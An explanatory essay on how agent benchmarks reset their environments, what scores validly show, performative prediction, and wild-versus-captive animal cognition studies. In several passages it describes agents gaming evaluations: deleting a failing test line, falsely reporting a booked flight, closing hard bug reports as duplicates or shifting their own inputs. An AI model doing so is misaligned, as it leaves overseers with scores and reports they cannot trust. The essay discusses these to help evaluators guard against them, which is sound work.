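# Fixed-environment benchmarks and agents that change their surroundings

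## Fixed test environments and what a valid score means

A fixed-environment benchmark tests AI agents by starting every attempt at a task from the same stored state of files, software, websites or a simulated world. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, editing files, clicking through a website or sending a message. Researchers and companies use these benchmarks to compare agents, track progress between models, and judge what a system can do before people rely on it.

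Agents change their surroundings. A coding agent rewrites the program it works on, and an agent in regular use may also build small tools for itself, keep notes, or alter a system that other agents depend on. A fixed-environment benchmark erases these changes between attempts. Whether this matters depends on what one wants to conclude from the score. Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for much longer, because they too test their subjects in one kind of place and draw conclusions about another.

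### One coding task, from copy to score

Suppose a public software project has a function that turns text into dates, and a user once reported that it crashes whenever the date is 29 February. The developers fixed the bug long ago and wrote tests for the fix. A benchmark designer now saves the project as it was just before the fix, along with the operating system, programming language and supporting packages it needs. The designer usually saves all of this as a Docker image, a file from which a computer can start any number of identical, isolated copies called containers. The saved version of the project is the task's starting state.

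The designer then has to check that the tests can distinguish a repaired program from a broken one. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of coding tasks, adds the new tests to the old code and runs the project's whole test suite, then applies the original repair and runs the suite again. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it. It also reruns each task three times and discards any whose results vary.

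The attempt begins when a harness starts a fresh container and gives the model the user's bug report. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions and passes its actions to the environment. The model issues a command to list the files, and the harness runs it and returns the output. The model opens the date function, writes a short script that reproduces the crash, edits the code and runs the script again. Dozens more exchanges may follow before the model signals that it has finished or runs out of time.

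A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, then turns the result into a score. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds coding tasks automatically, uses one of the simplest graders, which checks only the test script's exit code. Zero counts as a pass and anything else as a fail. *SWE-World* (2026) gives a score of 1 if the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and the tests that passed before still pass, and 0 otherwise. Its grader is a language model that reads the agent's edits and predicts the test results without running the code.

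Finally, the harness resets the environment by deleting the container. This removes the repair, the script and any notes the agent wrote, so the next attempt starts with the crash back in place.

"Fixed" therefore describes the starting state, not the states that follow. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment as a system with a state s_t at each step t. The agent takes an action a_t, and a transition function P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent sees only part of the state, so it chooses actions based on its history, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far. A fixed-environment benchmark holds s_0 and P constant across attempts, but later states differ between agents because their actions help produce those states. A reset returns the environment to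 s_0 and starts an empty history, so a series of short attempts is formally a different problem from one long run in an environment that is not reset.

### Four kinds of environmental change

Some tasks require the agent to change its environment, as in the repair of the date function. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives another example in its engineering guidance on evaluating agents. A flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but the task succeeds only if the airline's database now holds a reservation. The grader has to check the database because the transcript, the record of the agent's outputs and tool calls, could contain a false report. Changes like these, made during a run, don't cause problems for a frozen benchmark because they are what it is designed to measure.

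An agent can also change the test during its run. For example, the coding agent might fail to find the fault, open the test file and delete the line that checks 29 February. If the harness then runs that file, every test passes and the score is 1, although the function still crashes. An agent might also cause a false pass without intending to cheat, by tidying up a settings file that the tests load. The reset undoes the change before the next attempt, but the grader has already recorded the score. Designers can guard against this by withholding the deciding tests until the agent has finished, or by replacing the test files with clean copies before running them.

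Persistent change survives into later attempts or reaches other agents. Anthropic's engineers rely on it in a harness for long programming jobs, which Anthropic describes in a separate article. When a model's accumulated context starts to hamper its work, the harness starts a new agent with an empty context, and the old agent leaves a hand-off document with enough information for the new one to continue. The engineers also call this a reset, but it clears only the history and keeps what the agent has made, whereas a benchmark's reset clears both. A misleading hand-off document would harm the new agent's work, however capable that agent was.

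Drift is change between test runs that the tested agent did not cause. If a harness downloads a project's supporting packages afresh each time, a new release of one package in June can break a project that worked in May, and an agent tested in June will score lower. The difficulty of building stored environments gives some idea of the risk. *SWE-Compass* (2025), a coding benchmark, tried to build environments automatically from each project's listed requirements, and about 2% of the builds succeeded at first. Thirty expert annotators then used the build logs to find and fix missing packages, version conflicts and mismatched operating systems, eventually producing about 4,000 working images. The low initial success rate shows how heavily a program depends on software outside its own repository that other people can change. It does not measure drift, because a build can fail for reasons unrelated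 to the passage of time.

### Why designers freeze the environment

A stored image prevents drift in everything it contains, and the reset prevents changes from persisting between attempts. Both are useful mainly because they make results repeatable. Li and colleagues call real-world environments inherently irreproducible, which is a serious problem for evaluating agents because the same model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. To estimate how often it succeeds, an evaluator needs many attempts at the same task. Without the reset, a repair made in the first attempt would still be in place for the second, leaving the agent nothing to repair.

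If the environment is completely reset before each attempt, the attempts can count as independent draws. An agent that succeeds in k of n attempts then has an estimated success rate of k/n, with a standard error of roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. For example, 60 successes in 100 attempts give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of about five percentage points. Without the reset, this calculation is invalid because each attempt may depend on earlier ones, and there may be no single success rate to estimate.

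Safety is another reason to use a test environment. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system. Training or testing it on public roads would be slow and would put people at risk. They also mention the cost of real-world trials and the privacy of the data an agent might handle. If a coding agent runs a destructive command inside a container, it destroys only a copy, and the evaluator can start another.

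Freezing the environment also gives competing agents the same starting conditions. When two companies' agents work on the same stored repository, neither can benefit from an easier version of the problem or from anything the other left behind. The comparison can still be unfair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that a person and a machine can receive the same photograph and still process different images, because human vision is sharp only at its centre while a machine may take in the whole picture at one resolution. Similarly, two coding agents in one harness may work on the same files under unequal constraints if the harness presents its tools in a form that only one of the models handles well.

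Despite these benefits, designers such as Li and colleagues acknowledge that hand-built simulations take a great deal of work and cover a limited range of situations.

### From a score to a capability

A score records what happened in certain runs, but its readers usually want to know about a capability, meaning what the system would reliably succeed at under stated conditions if it tried. Cognitive scientists have long marked this gap by distinguishing competence from performance, a distinction Firestone traces to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the knowledge that underlies a behaviour, and performance is the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them objects floating without support, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface. This suggests that the infants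 expected the objects to fall, and that poor control of their hands had hidden this knowledge.

Removing an obstacle can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but the reason might be their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone considers this stronger evidence that the competence is absent, because the test had removed the most obvious obstacle.

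Researchers now apply the same distinction to language models, as in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reviews work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's side demands can hide what a model is able to do. For example, an agent may repair the date function correctly and still fail because it saved the answer in the wrong format. Conversely, an agent that has memorised the published repair can pass by reproducing it, without being able to find a fault in unfamiliar code.

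Harding and Sharadin (2024) define capability in a way that deals with both errors. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) report the definition in *Just aware enough*: a model has a capability if, under a set of appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Because success must be reliable, a single lucky success is not enough. A refusal, or a run that the agent spent on something else, does not prove inability, since the model was not trying to do the task. Harding and Sharadin also require non-coincidence, which excludes success that comes from memorising the answer or gaming the test.

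How the definition applies then depends largely on which conditions are "appropriate". The definition cannot settle that, because it depends on what someone wants to know. A benchmark that resets before every task tests an agent without access to any of its earlier work. The resulting score understates what the agent can do if it does far better with a month of its own notes, and overstates it if the notes contain errors that accumulate.

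Meertens and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Hernández-Orallo, who would evaluate specialised systems by the task and more general systems by their abilities. They doubt that this division works in practice, because many specialised systems operate in changing surroundings among other agents, where success calls on broader abilities. They therefore want a battery of tasks, with separate measures of consistency, resistance to disturbance and adaptation to new conditions. On that view, a high score from one starting state in a fixed environment is evidence about the task, but it can't support a claim about the ability without tests under varied conditions.

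### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability, or "construct", it is supposed to measure. Nobody can directly observe a construct such as skill in repairing software. A coding score loses construct validity if the tests are so weak that a wrong repair passes, or if the agents have seen the answers. Construct validity presupposes protocol validity, which means the run followed the rules under which the score makes sense.

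External validity typically refers to whether a finding from one group of people under one set of conditions also holds for other people, tasks and situations, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*. For an agent, the other situations include different repositories, a different harness and next year's versions of the same packages.

Ecological validity now commonly means the degree to which test conditions resemble those in which the behaviour normally occurs. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, used it instead for the correlation between a sensory cue and a property of the world, such as between the haziness of a hill's outline and the hill's distance. Later writers confused the term with another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design, in which researchers sample situations as carefully as they sample people.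 Researchers must specify the conditions to which they want to generalise, and then show how the experiment represents those conditions.

Holleman and colleagues think the modern use of "ecological validity" does more harm than good. Researchers seldom explain what standard they are applying when they say a study lacks it, so they could make the same complaint about almost any experiment. Resemblance to real conditions is also an uncertain guide to external validity. An artificial puzzle may expose a weakness that appears everywhere, even though a lifelike copy of one company's website may reveal little about another company's. Research on AI environments has a similar problem. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but few researchers have studied how to evaluate its fidelity.

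Holleman and colleagues recommend a more useful approach, naming the context of interest. They cite the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who observed that a strange laboratory room makes young children more anxious and less socially competent. That is a serious defect in a study of how children behave at home, but the same room serves well in a study of how they respond to a strange place. Clinical neuropsychologists have similarly asked whether a patient's test result predicts trouble with cooking or shopping for food.

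The same reasoning applies to a frozen coding benchmark. A score of 60% can be good evidence that an agent, in a particular harness, repairs about that share of a particular set of stored faults. It is weaker evidence that the agent will repair faults in code it has not seen. It gives no direct evidence about whether a company's software will be in better order after the agent has spent six months making changes that accumulate. Whether such a benchmark is valid therefore depends on which claim the score is used to support.

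## Theoretical arguments about resetting the environment

An agent can face the same tasks in a benchmark as in six months of regular use but start them from different states. Without resets, it starts its tenth task in whatever state the first nine left the environment. Theorists in several fields have worked out the consequences, mostly without language models in mind.

### Two ways to average success

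Let q_A(s) be the probability that agent A succeeds when it starts from state s, where the state includes the task itself and the files, software and notes around it. A fixed-environment benchmark draws every starting state from a distribution ρ that its designer has chosen. It therefore estimates a reset average:

R(A) = E_{s∼ρ}[q_A(s)]

In lasting use, only the first starting state comes from ρ. After that, the agent's earlier actions help to determine the distribution of states in which its i-th task begins, written d_i^A. Over n tasks this gives a lasting average:

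L_n(A) = (1/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} E_{s∼d_i^A}[q_A(s)]

Robotics researchers use a fuller version of this distinction, because with a real robot there is nobody to put the mug back on the table a million times. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines two scores. The first is the expected reward when each test run starts from a fresh draw from ρ. The second is the average reward over the robot's whole lifetime after a single draw from ρ, lim_{h→∞} (1/h) E[Σ_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t, a_t)]. For a cleaning robot, the first score measures how well it cleans a messy home, and the second measures how clean the home stays. There is a continuum between the two settings, depending on how often the robot is reset. Training programs typically reset a simulated robot every 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas a person who intervenes every few hours or days would reset it every 100,000 to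 1,000,000 steps.

Call L_n(A) − R(A) the agent's carry-over. It is positive if the agent's earlier work helps its later work, and negative if it gets in the way. Agent A keeps its lead over agent B in lasting use exactly when

R(A) − R(B) > [L_n(B) − R(B)] − [L_n(A) − R(A)],

that is, when A's lead on the benchmark is larger than B's advantage in carry-over. If saved notes raise both agents' success by 15 percentage points, the ranking stands.

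The ranking is also safe if the agents change their surroundings very little. Suppose the starting state differs from the one the benchmark would have supplied in at most a share δ of tasks. An agent's success rate can then move by at most δ, so a lead greater than 2δ can't disappear. For example, a lead of ten points would survive if fewer than one task in twenty began in an altered state. But an agent that works in one repository for months alters nearly every later starting state, at least slightly, so this guarantee rarely applies. To use it, researchers would have to know which alterations affect success, and they can't learn that from a test that erases them all.

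### A worked reversal

Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks and leaves nothing useful behind. Agent B succeeds on 50% if it works on each task directly. If it instead spends the first task building a tool, it scores zero on that task and succeeds on 80% of the tasks that follow.

With resets, A leads B by 60% to 50%. Without them, A's expected total after n tasks is 0.6n and B's is 0.8(n − 1). B moves ahead when 0.8(n − 1) > 0.6n, or n > 4.

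| Tasks without a reset | A's expected successes | B's expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 39.2 |

This comparison favors B, whose tool works immediately and never breaks. If the tool raised B's success rate to only 62%, B would need more than 31 tasks to overtake A. If the tool instead breaks after each use with probability b, and B has to give up a whole task to rebuild it, B's long-run average success rate is 0.8/(1 + b), which falls to A's 60% when b is one third.

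A ranking can also reverse without any tool. If A takes shortcuts that lower its success rate by one percentage point on each later task, its average drops below a steady 50% after 22 tasks.

B's score also depends on what it expects. Building the tool beats B's direct approach from the third task onwards, so B should build if it expects to keep the tool that long. If B builds in a benchmark that resets after every task, it scores zero every time. If developers have trained B on such benchmarks, it may have learned never to build, and it might then score only 50% even where the tool would last.

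In one simulation by Sharma and colleagues, a robot gripper carries a mug to one of four places on a table, and the ranking of two training methods depended on how they were scored. One method let the robot keep learning without resets. The other, R3L, also repeatedly disturbed the scene so that the robot had to practise from new positions. Tested from fresh starts, the R3L robot scored 0.96 out of 1 and the other 0.32. Over the training lifetime, R3L earned an average reward of 0.001 and the plain method 0.012. Sharma and colleagues explain that the plain method gains by staying at the goal and collecting reward, while competing methods have an explicit incentive to explore. The lifetime score therefore reflects the reward lost to practice as well as the effect of going without resets, and each figure averages only five training runs. The result shows that two reasonable scores can rank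 two methods differently, but it does not isolate the reset as the cause.

### Adapting the environment

The idea behind agent B is older than language models. In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh observes that a creature can adapt to its environment, move to another one, or change the one it has. Beavers build dams, and chimpanzees leave good nut-cracking stones where they will need them again. Biologists study the evolutionary effects of such changes as niche construction. Kirsh argues that changing the environment is useful because no body suits every task. Legs built for speed on flat ground work poorly on rocks, but a creature with such legs can clear a path.

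Kirsh describes a task as a directed graph whose points are states and whose arrows are actions. Some of the states count as success, and each action takes time or energy or carries risk. A creature performs the task by moving along the arrows. It can also take what Kirsh calls task-external actions, which change the graph itself by removing a difficult starting state, adding an action, or changing where an action leads.

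Agent B's tool-building is a task-external action. It does not advance the first task, but it adds a shorter route to success in every later task. A benchmark that scores each graph separately and then restores it will measure the effort spent on such an action but not its benefit.

A change that helps with one task can hurt performance on another. A stone left in a convenient place might also attract predators, so Kirsh judges a change by the creature's total performance across all its tasks. Similarly, a script that speeds up one agent's repairs might break another team's release process. Even a long-run average would miss this harm if it covered only the first agent's tasks.

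Kirsh's "Just Say No" strategy complicates treating the lasting average as the true measure of ability. A beaver that passes over difficult streams succeeds more often without building any better. Similarly, an agent in regular use could raise its success rate by handing difficult requests to a person. That may be good judgement, and the agent's owner may value it, but it is different from being able to do the difficult tasks. A benchmark that assigns the tasks can count every refusal as a failure.

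Kirsh also discusses changes that reduce the thinking the graph requires without altering the graph. Someone who sorts a hand of cards by suit gains no new legal moves, but can see the available ones more easily. An agent's notes often work this way. For example, they may record where a function is without changing the function.

Researchers in automated planning reached a related idea through engineering. Much of the work in that field assumed that an agent finds regularities in the world and exploits them. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, point out that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can also create and maintain regularities. A person who always hangs their keys on the same hook doesn't need to get better at searching for them. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already classified these kinds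 of stability and described the trade-offs they bring in learning and planning.

A reset keeps the environment stable regardless of what the agent does. It puts the keys back on the hook even for an agent that would have dropped them on the floor. The benchmark score therefore doesn't reflect whether an agent keeps its workspace in order.

### Taking the tool away

If an agent works with a lasting tool, it isn't obvious where the agent ends. Research on extended cognition has often treated a person and a tool as one system that performs the task together. On that view, a reset removes part of the system, and the score measures only the rest. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, accepts that people and tools often perform tasks as one system, but asks what people can still do after they lose the tool. He calls a tool complementary if its users keep the skill they gained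 through it, as with paper maps, and competitive if they come to depend on it and their unaided skill declines, as with satellite navigation.

His model tracks a person's competence c, meaning performance without the tool, and reliance x, the probability of leaving a step to the tool:

dc/dt = r(1 − x)(c_max − c) − μxc

dx/dt = βaσ(c_0 − c)(1 − x) − (α(1 − a) + e)x

In the competence equation, people gain skill at rate r from the steps they do themselves and lose it at rate μ through the steps they hand over. The ceiling c_max is the share of the tool's workings that a user could reconstruct mentally, which is high for a map and low for satellite navigation. In the reliance equation, a is the tool's availability, and σ is a steep S-shaped function, so the temptation to use the tool grows sharply once competence falls below c_0. The constant β sets how strong that temptation is, while α and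 e set how quickly people stop relying on the tool.

Low competence encourages reliance on the tool, which lowers competence further, so the model has two stable outcomes over a range of tool availability. With Krakauer's chosen parameters, a skilled user keeps the skill until availability passes about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, then falls to a competence of about 0.07. Making the tool scarcer restores the skill only when availability drops below about 0.38. Two people with identical access can end up in opposite states, depending on whether they first learned the skill or adopted the tool.

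Krakauer cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies that supports the decay term. In it, skill loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. His evidence for the two stable outcomes is only correlational, and includes reports of airline pilots who avoid manual flying because they have lost confidence in it. He proposes testing the idea directly by making a tool more available and then less available to the same people.

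The model concerns human users, and its decay term has no obvious counterpart in a language model whose weights stay fixed. Running a script that parses dates doesn't make a language model like that forget how to parse them itself. The removal test is still informative, because a company might move Agent B to another system or delete its files by accident. That company needs to know that B succeeds on 80% of tasks with its tool and 50% after losing it. The reset average is useful here because it excludes the tool.

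### Predictions that change the data

Machine-learning theorists found the same difficulty in models that only make predictions. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

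Ordinary statistical learning looks for model parameters θ with the smallest expected loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution D(θ) that depends on which model is in use. They define the performative risk as

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)],

where Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error. The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and influences the data on which its errors count.

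Their biased-coin example is simple enough to show a ranking reversal. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX and is scored by squared error. ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. If ε is zero, the best choice is θ = μ. Otherwise, the choice with the lowest performative risk is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and a cautious model has θ = 0.2 while a bold one has θ = ⅓. On data collected before either model had any influence, the cautious model's expected loss is 0.210 and the bold model's is 0.228. Once each model is in use and affecting its own coin, the cautious model's expected loss is 0.194 and the bold model's is 0.183, so the ranking reverses. Bold predictions do well in use partly because they make the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

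Perdomo and colleagues also study what happens when developers retrain in response to changing data. Retraining can settle at a stable point, where the current model is already the best one for the data it produces. In the coin example this point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25, which differs from both the best choice on frozen data and the best choice in use. Retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. They formalize the second condition as W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖₂, where W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

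Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of when people deploy it or what they deployed before, which limits what their theory can show about agents. Agent B violates this assumption because its environment is different after it builds the tool. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the data depend on earlier models too, since different groups of people learn about a new model and adjust to it at different speeds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this version as closer to a full decision process, in which the current distribution is the state and deploying a model is the action. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. An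 agent whose environment is never reset fits this description, with the added difficulty that it acts many times within each task.

### When changing the task counts as cheating

The bold coin model did better partly by making its own problem easier. Whether that deserves credit depends on what the designer wanted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It could improve its score by understanding its readers better, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. They don't regard all such shifts as bad. For example, an effective collision warning leads drivers to avoid the crashes it predicts.

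Krueger and colleagues designed two small tests of whether a learning algorithm would exploit a shift its designers did not want. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes easier to predict. A learner fails to the extent that it accepts a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later.

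The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The designers want the agent to consider only the current round, so the agent passes if it defects.

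This game is a small version of agent B's choice. If an evaluator resets the game after each round and picks the previous move at random, defecting earns 0 on average and cooperating earns −½. If the game continues without resets, steady cooperation earns 0 per round and steady defection earns −½. The ranking reverses, but this time the behaviour that gives up immediate reward for more later is cooperation, which the designers were trying to prevent.

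Plain learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. The learners now often failed, especially in large populations, although the reward function had not changed. Q-learning, a simple method without this selection, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

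As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, in which the learners rotate among copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from the effects of its own actions. This removes the reward for investing in an environment, much as a reset does. In the small tests, context swapping brought failures close to the baseline, although unwanted cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and very frequent selection. It did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of news readers, where population-based training raised accuracy and changed readers' interests faster. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change readers, it shows that selection can speed up such a shift, but not how often real recommenders cause one.

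Dropping the reset from an agent benchmark requires care. An average score over a long run without resets rewards an agent for building a good tool, but it may equally reward an agent for closing difficult bug reports as duplicates or for teaching users to ask only for what it does well. An evaluator who leaves the environment running needs a way to tell these behaviors apart, such as checking the final state of the software or giving every agent the same fixed set of tasks.

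### The case for matched conditions

The arguments so far show that a reset can hide something important, but defenders of controlled tests reply that an uncontrolled test can hide even more. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this case. If two agents search the live web and one fails, the cause may be its reasoning or a page that went offline in the hour between the two runs, and the final score can't distinguish between them. A small difference early in a run may also change the next action and everything after it.

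Zhu and colleagues ask evaluators to declare two things before choosing any controls. The first is the candidate boundary, which defines what is being tested. The candidate might be a language model in a standard harness, or a complete agent with its own prompts, tools and memory. The second is the condition policy, which is the choice to hold everything outside that boundary constant or vary it deliberately. Scores of 62 and 58 support a claim about the models if both ran in the same harness, but if each developer built a separate harness, the scores compare complete agents and don't show which model is better.

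They support this with comparisons from engineering. Engineers test two aircraft wings in the same airflow so that they can attribute any difference to the wings, but the result does not guarantee how either wing will perform in untested weather. Testing an engine on a bench and timing a car on a racetrack both give valid measurements, but a faster lap does not prove that the car has the better engine.

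On this account, whether memory lasts from one task to the next is a choice made in the harness. Evaluators who compare models must give them all the same memory policy. Those who compare complete agents can let each agent manage memory in its own way and count better management as a real advantage.

Zhu and colleagues also answer the objection that sandboxes sacrifice ecological validity. They argue that a fair comparison requires matched environmental specifications and external conditions, but not identical trajectories. Both agents should face the same kinds of task, permissions, grader and budget, but may then act quite differently. Evaluators can do this with stored websites, simulators that replay the same random events, or repeated pairs of live runs, though each supports a somewhat different claim. They should choose an environment that suits the claim and report it with the score.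 Zhu and colleagues therefore see controlled and live tests as complementary.

### Does matching settle the ranking?

This reply removes any contradiction in the case of agents A and B. A is better at single tasks from a fresh start, and B is better over a run of five or more tasks in which it keeps its tool. A leaderboard can show both results.

It also shows that control doesn't require a reset after every task. An evaluator could give agents A and B separate copies of one environment, assign both the same ten tasks in the same order, and restore the copies only after the tenth. The comparison is fair because both agents start under the same conditions, and the environments then diverge through the agents' own actions.

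This design yields fewer independent results because tasks within a sequence depend on one another. A hundred tasks in ten sequences give ten independent results instead of a hundred. For example, if an agent averages 72% and its sequence averages have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error is about 6.3 points. Treating the hundred tasks as independent would give 4.5 points, overstating the precision.

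With matching, the evaluator still has to decide how long the sequence should be, and the result depends on that choice because A does better over three tasks but B does better over thirty. The order and variety of tasks also matter, since a tool for repairing date functions is of little use if the next nine tasks concern images. Zhu and colleagues' framework requires evaluators to declare these choices, but evaluators can justify them only if they know how the agent will be used. Sharma and colleagues similarly recommend the lifetime score for robots that will operate continually in changing surroundings.

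Evaluators can also control too much. Zhu and colleagues list the state of the environment among the things that evaluators must fix, match, or measure and adjust for when comparing models directly. This is sound at the start of a sequence of tasks, but resetting the environment before every task would erase the difference that B's tool made. Giving A a copy of the tool would also match the conditions, but the test would then compare how well the agents use a tool and ignore B's ability to make one. Given Zhu and colleagues' distinction between specifications and trajectories, their requirement is better read as matching the initial state and treating later states as results of what the agents did.

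Separate copies do not help when agents share an environment. If agents A and B work in one repository, A may use B's tool, and A's success rate then depends on whether B is there. The evaluator can score the group as a whole and compare it with another group, but then neither agent has its own score. Varying the environment in advance is only a partial substitute, because the evaluator would have to guess which states the agents will create together. Zhu and colleagues concede more generally that no finite set of altered conditions can establish robustness in every setting where people might use an agent.

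## Experiments comparing wild and captive animals

Biologists have occasionally tested a species in two settings by giving the same task to captive and wild members. Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021), in *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys*, use the term "captivity effect" for a measurable cognitive difference between the two groups. Such differences matter because researchers run most experiments on animal cognition in captivity and often generalise the results to the whole species.

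Direct comparisons are rare. McCune, Jablonski and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier work in *Captive jays exhibit reduced problem-solving performance compared to wild conspecifics* and found only two studies that had statistically compared wild and captive performance, one on spotted hyenas and one on great tits. They added a third study, on jays.

### Jays and a log with four doors

Mexican jays live in stable flocks and dig food out of hiding places. McCune and colleagues worked with seven flocks in Arizona. They carved four compartments into a log and put food in each, behind a transparent door. One door lifted like a hatch, one swung out like a car door, one pulled out like a drawer and one pushed inwards. Before the experiment, each flock fed from the log with the doors open until the birds no longer seemed afraid of it.

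The researchers then trapped ten jays from five of the flocks and kept them in pairs in large aviaries for up to three weeks. They tested a wild group of seven birds, one from each flock, each on its own territory, while keeping the rest of the flock away from the log. Each bird had up to six trials of up to two hours. Once a bird had opened a door three times, they left that door open to encourage the bird to try the others.

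Four of the seven wild jays opened all four doors, and three of those birds did so within a single trial. Three of the ten captive jays opened all four, none in fewer than three trials. These counts alone are weak evidence, because randomly assigning the seven successes among the 17 birds would put four or more in the wild group about 27% of the time. The timing is stronger evidence. At any given moment, a wild jay was about seven times as likely as a captive one to open a door it had not opened before, although the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 41. When McCune and colleagues randomly reassigned birds to the two groups 1,000 times, 7% of the reassignments produced a significant difference, slightly above the usual 5% false-positive rate.

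Once a jay had opened a door, the time it took to do so twice more did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups may still have learned at different speeds, since the estimated ratio was 1.9 in favour of the wild birds, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.7. McCune and colleagues also think the task was too easy to reveal differences in learning, because each door needed only one simple movement.

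The groups worked for different food. Wild jays were eager for peanuts, but the captive jays rarely came to the log for them and instead recovered peanuts they had hidden around the aviary. The researchers therefore switched the captive birds to mealworms and waxworms and withheld their food overnight. McCune and colleagues argue that both measures should have helped the captive birds, which makes the wild birds' advantage harder to dismiss.

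The captive jays spent about as much of the trials within two metres of the log as the wild jays did, but touched its doors less often, about 110 times per bird compared with 182 in the wild. On average, captive jays opened a door once in every 20 touches and wild jays once in every 22. These figures combine first and repeated openings, but they suggest that the wild jays were more successful mainly because they tried more often, not because their attempts were better. McCune and colleagues propose that a captive jay with one companion may have had to watch for danger more than a wild jay with up to nine flockmates nearby, but they did not record vigilance to test this.

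How the researchers chose the birds could also have contributed. The captive jays had all been bold enough to enter a trap. Each wild subject was the first in its flock to touch the closed log, and this may have selected unusually keen birds. However, McCune and colleagues found no significant relation between a jay's boldness score and its success.

### Reversal learning in great tits

Cauchoix, Hermer and colleagues (2017), in *Cognition in the field*, found no such gap between wild and captive great tits. They used a reversal-learning task, which measures how readily an animal gives up a choice that used to earn a reward. Each bird wore a ring with an electronic tag so that an automated box could recognise it and track its progress. The box had two lit keys and a wheel that delivered food.

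The first key a bird pecked became its preferred side, and the box kept rewarding that side until the bird made nine correct pecks in training. Then only the other key earned food. If the bird pecked the old key, the lights went out and the box stopped responding to that bird for 15 seconds or until another bird arrived. The bird completed the first reversal when nine of ten consecutive pecks were correct. The box then moved the reward back to the original side and switched it again each time the bird met the same standard.

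A bird that had learned only that choosing left was rewarded would do badly after a switch. In both settings, the birds became more accurate and needed fewer pecks over successive reversals. Cauchoix and colleagues leave open whether the birds had learned a rule about switching or were less hindered by old habits.

Twenty of the 34 wild birds that visited a box completed the first reversal, as did 17 of the 29 captive birds (59% in both groups). The two groups also had similar learning curves. Fifteen wild birds and 12 captive birds completed ten reversals, but only five in each group reached the 48th, so comparisons of the later stages depend on very few birds.

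Participation differed more. All 29 captive birds came to the box, compared with 34 of the 54 wild birds (63%) that researchers had tagged in the area. Some of the missing birds may have died or moved away, since tagging had started four months earlier. Cauchoix and colleagues therefore calculated success among visitors, which is reasonable for a study of learning. For estimating what share of a wild population will complete the task, the relevant figure is closer to 20 of 54, or 37%.

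The equal success rates are not strong evidence that wild and captive birds perform equally well. With groups this small, a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 24 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also tested the wild birds in 2015 and the captive birds in 2016, at different sites. Like the jays, the captive tits refused the wild birds' reward of sunflower seeds and worked for mealworms instead. The captive tits also went without food before each session.

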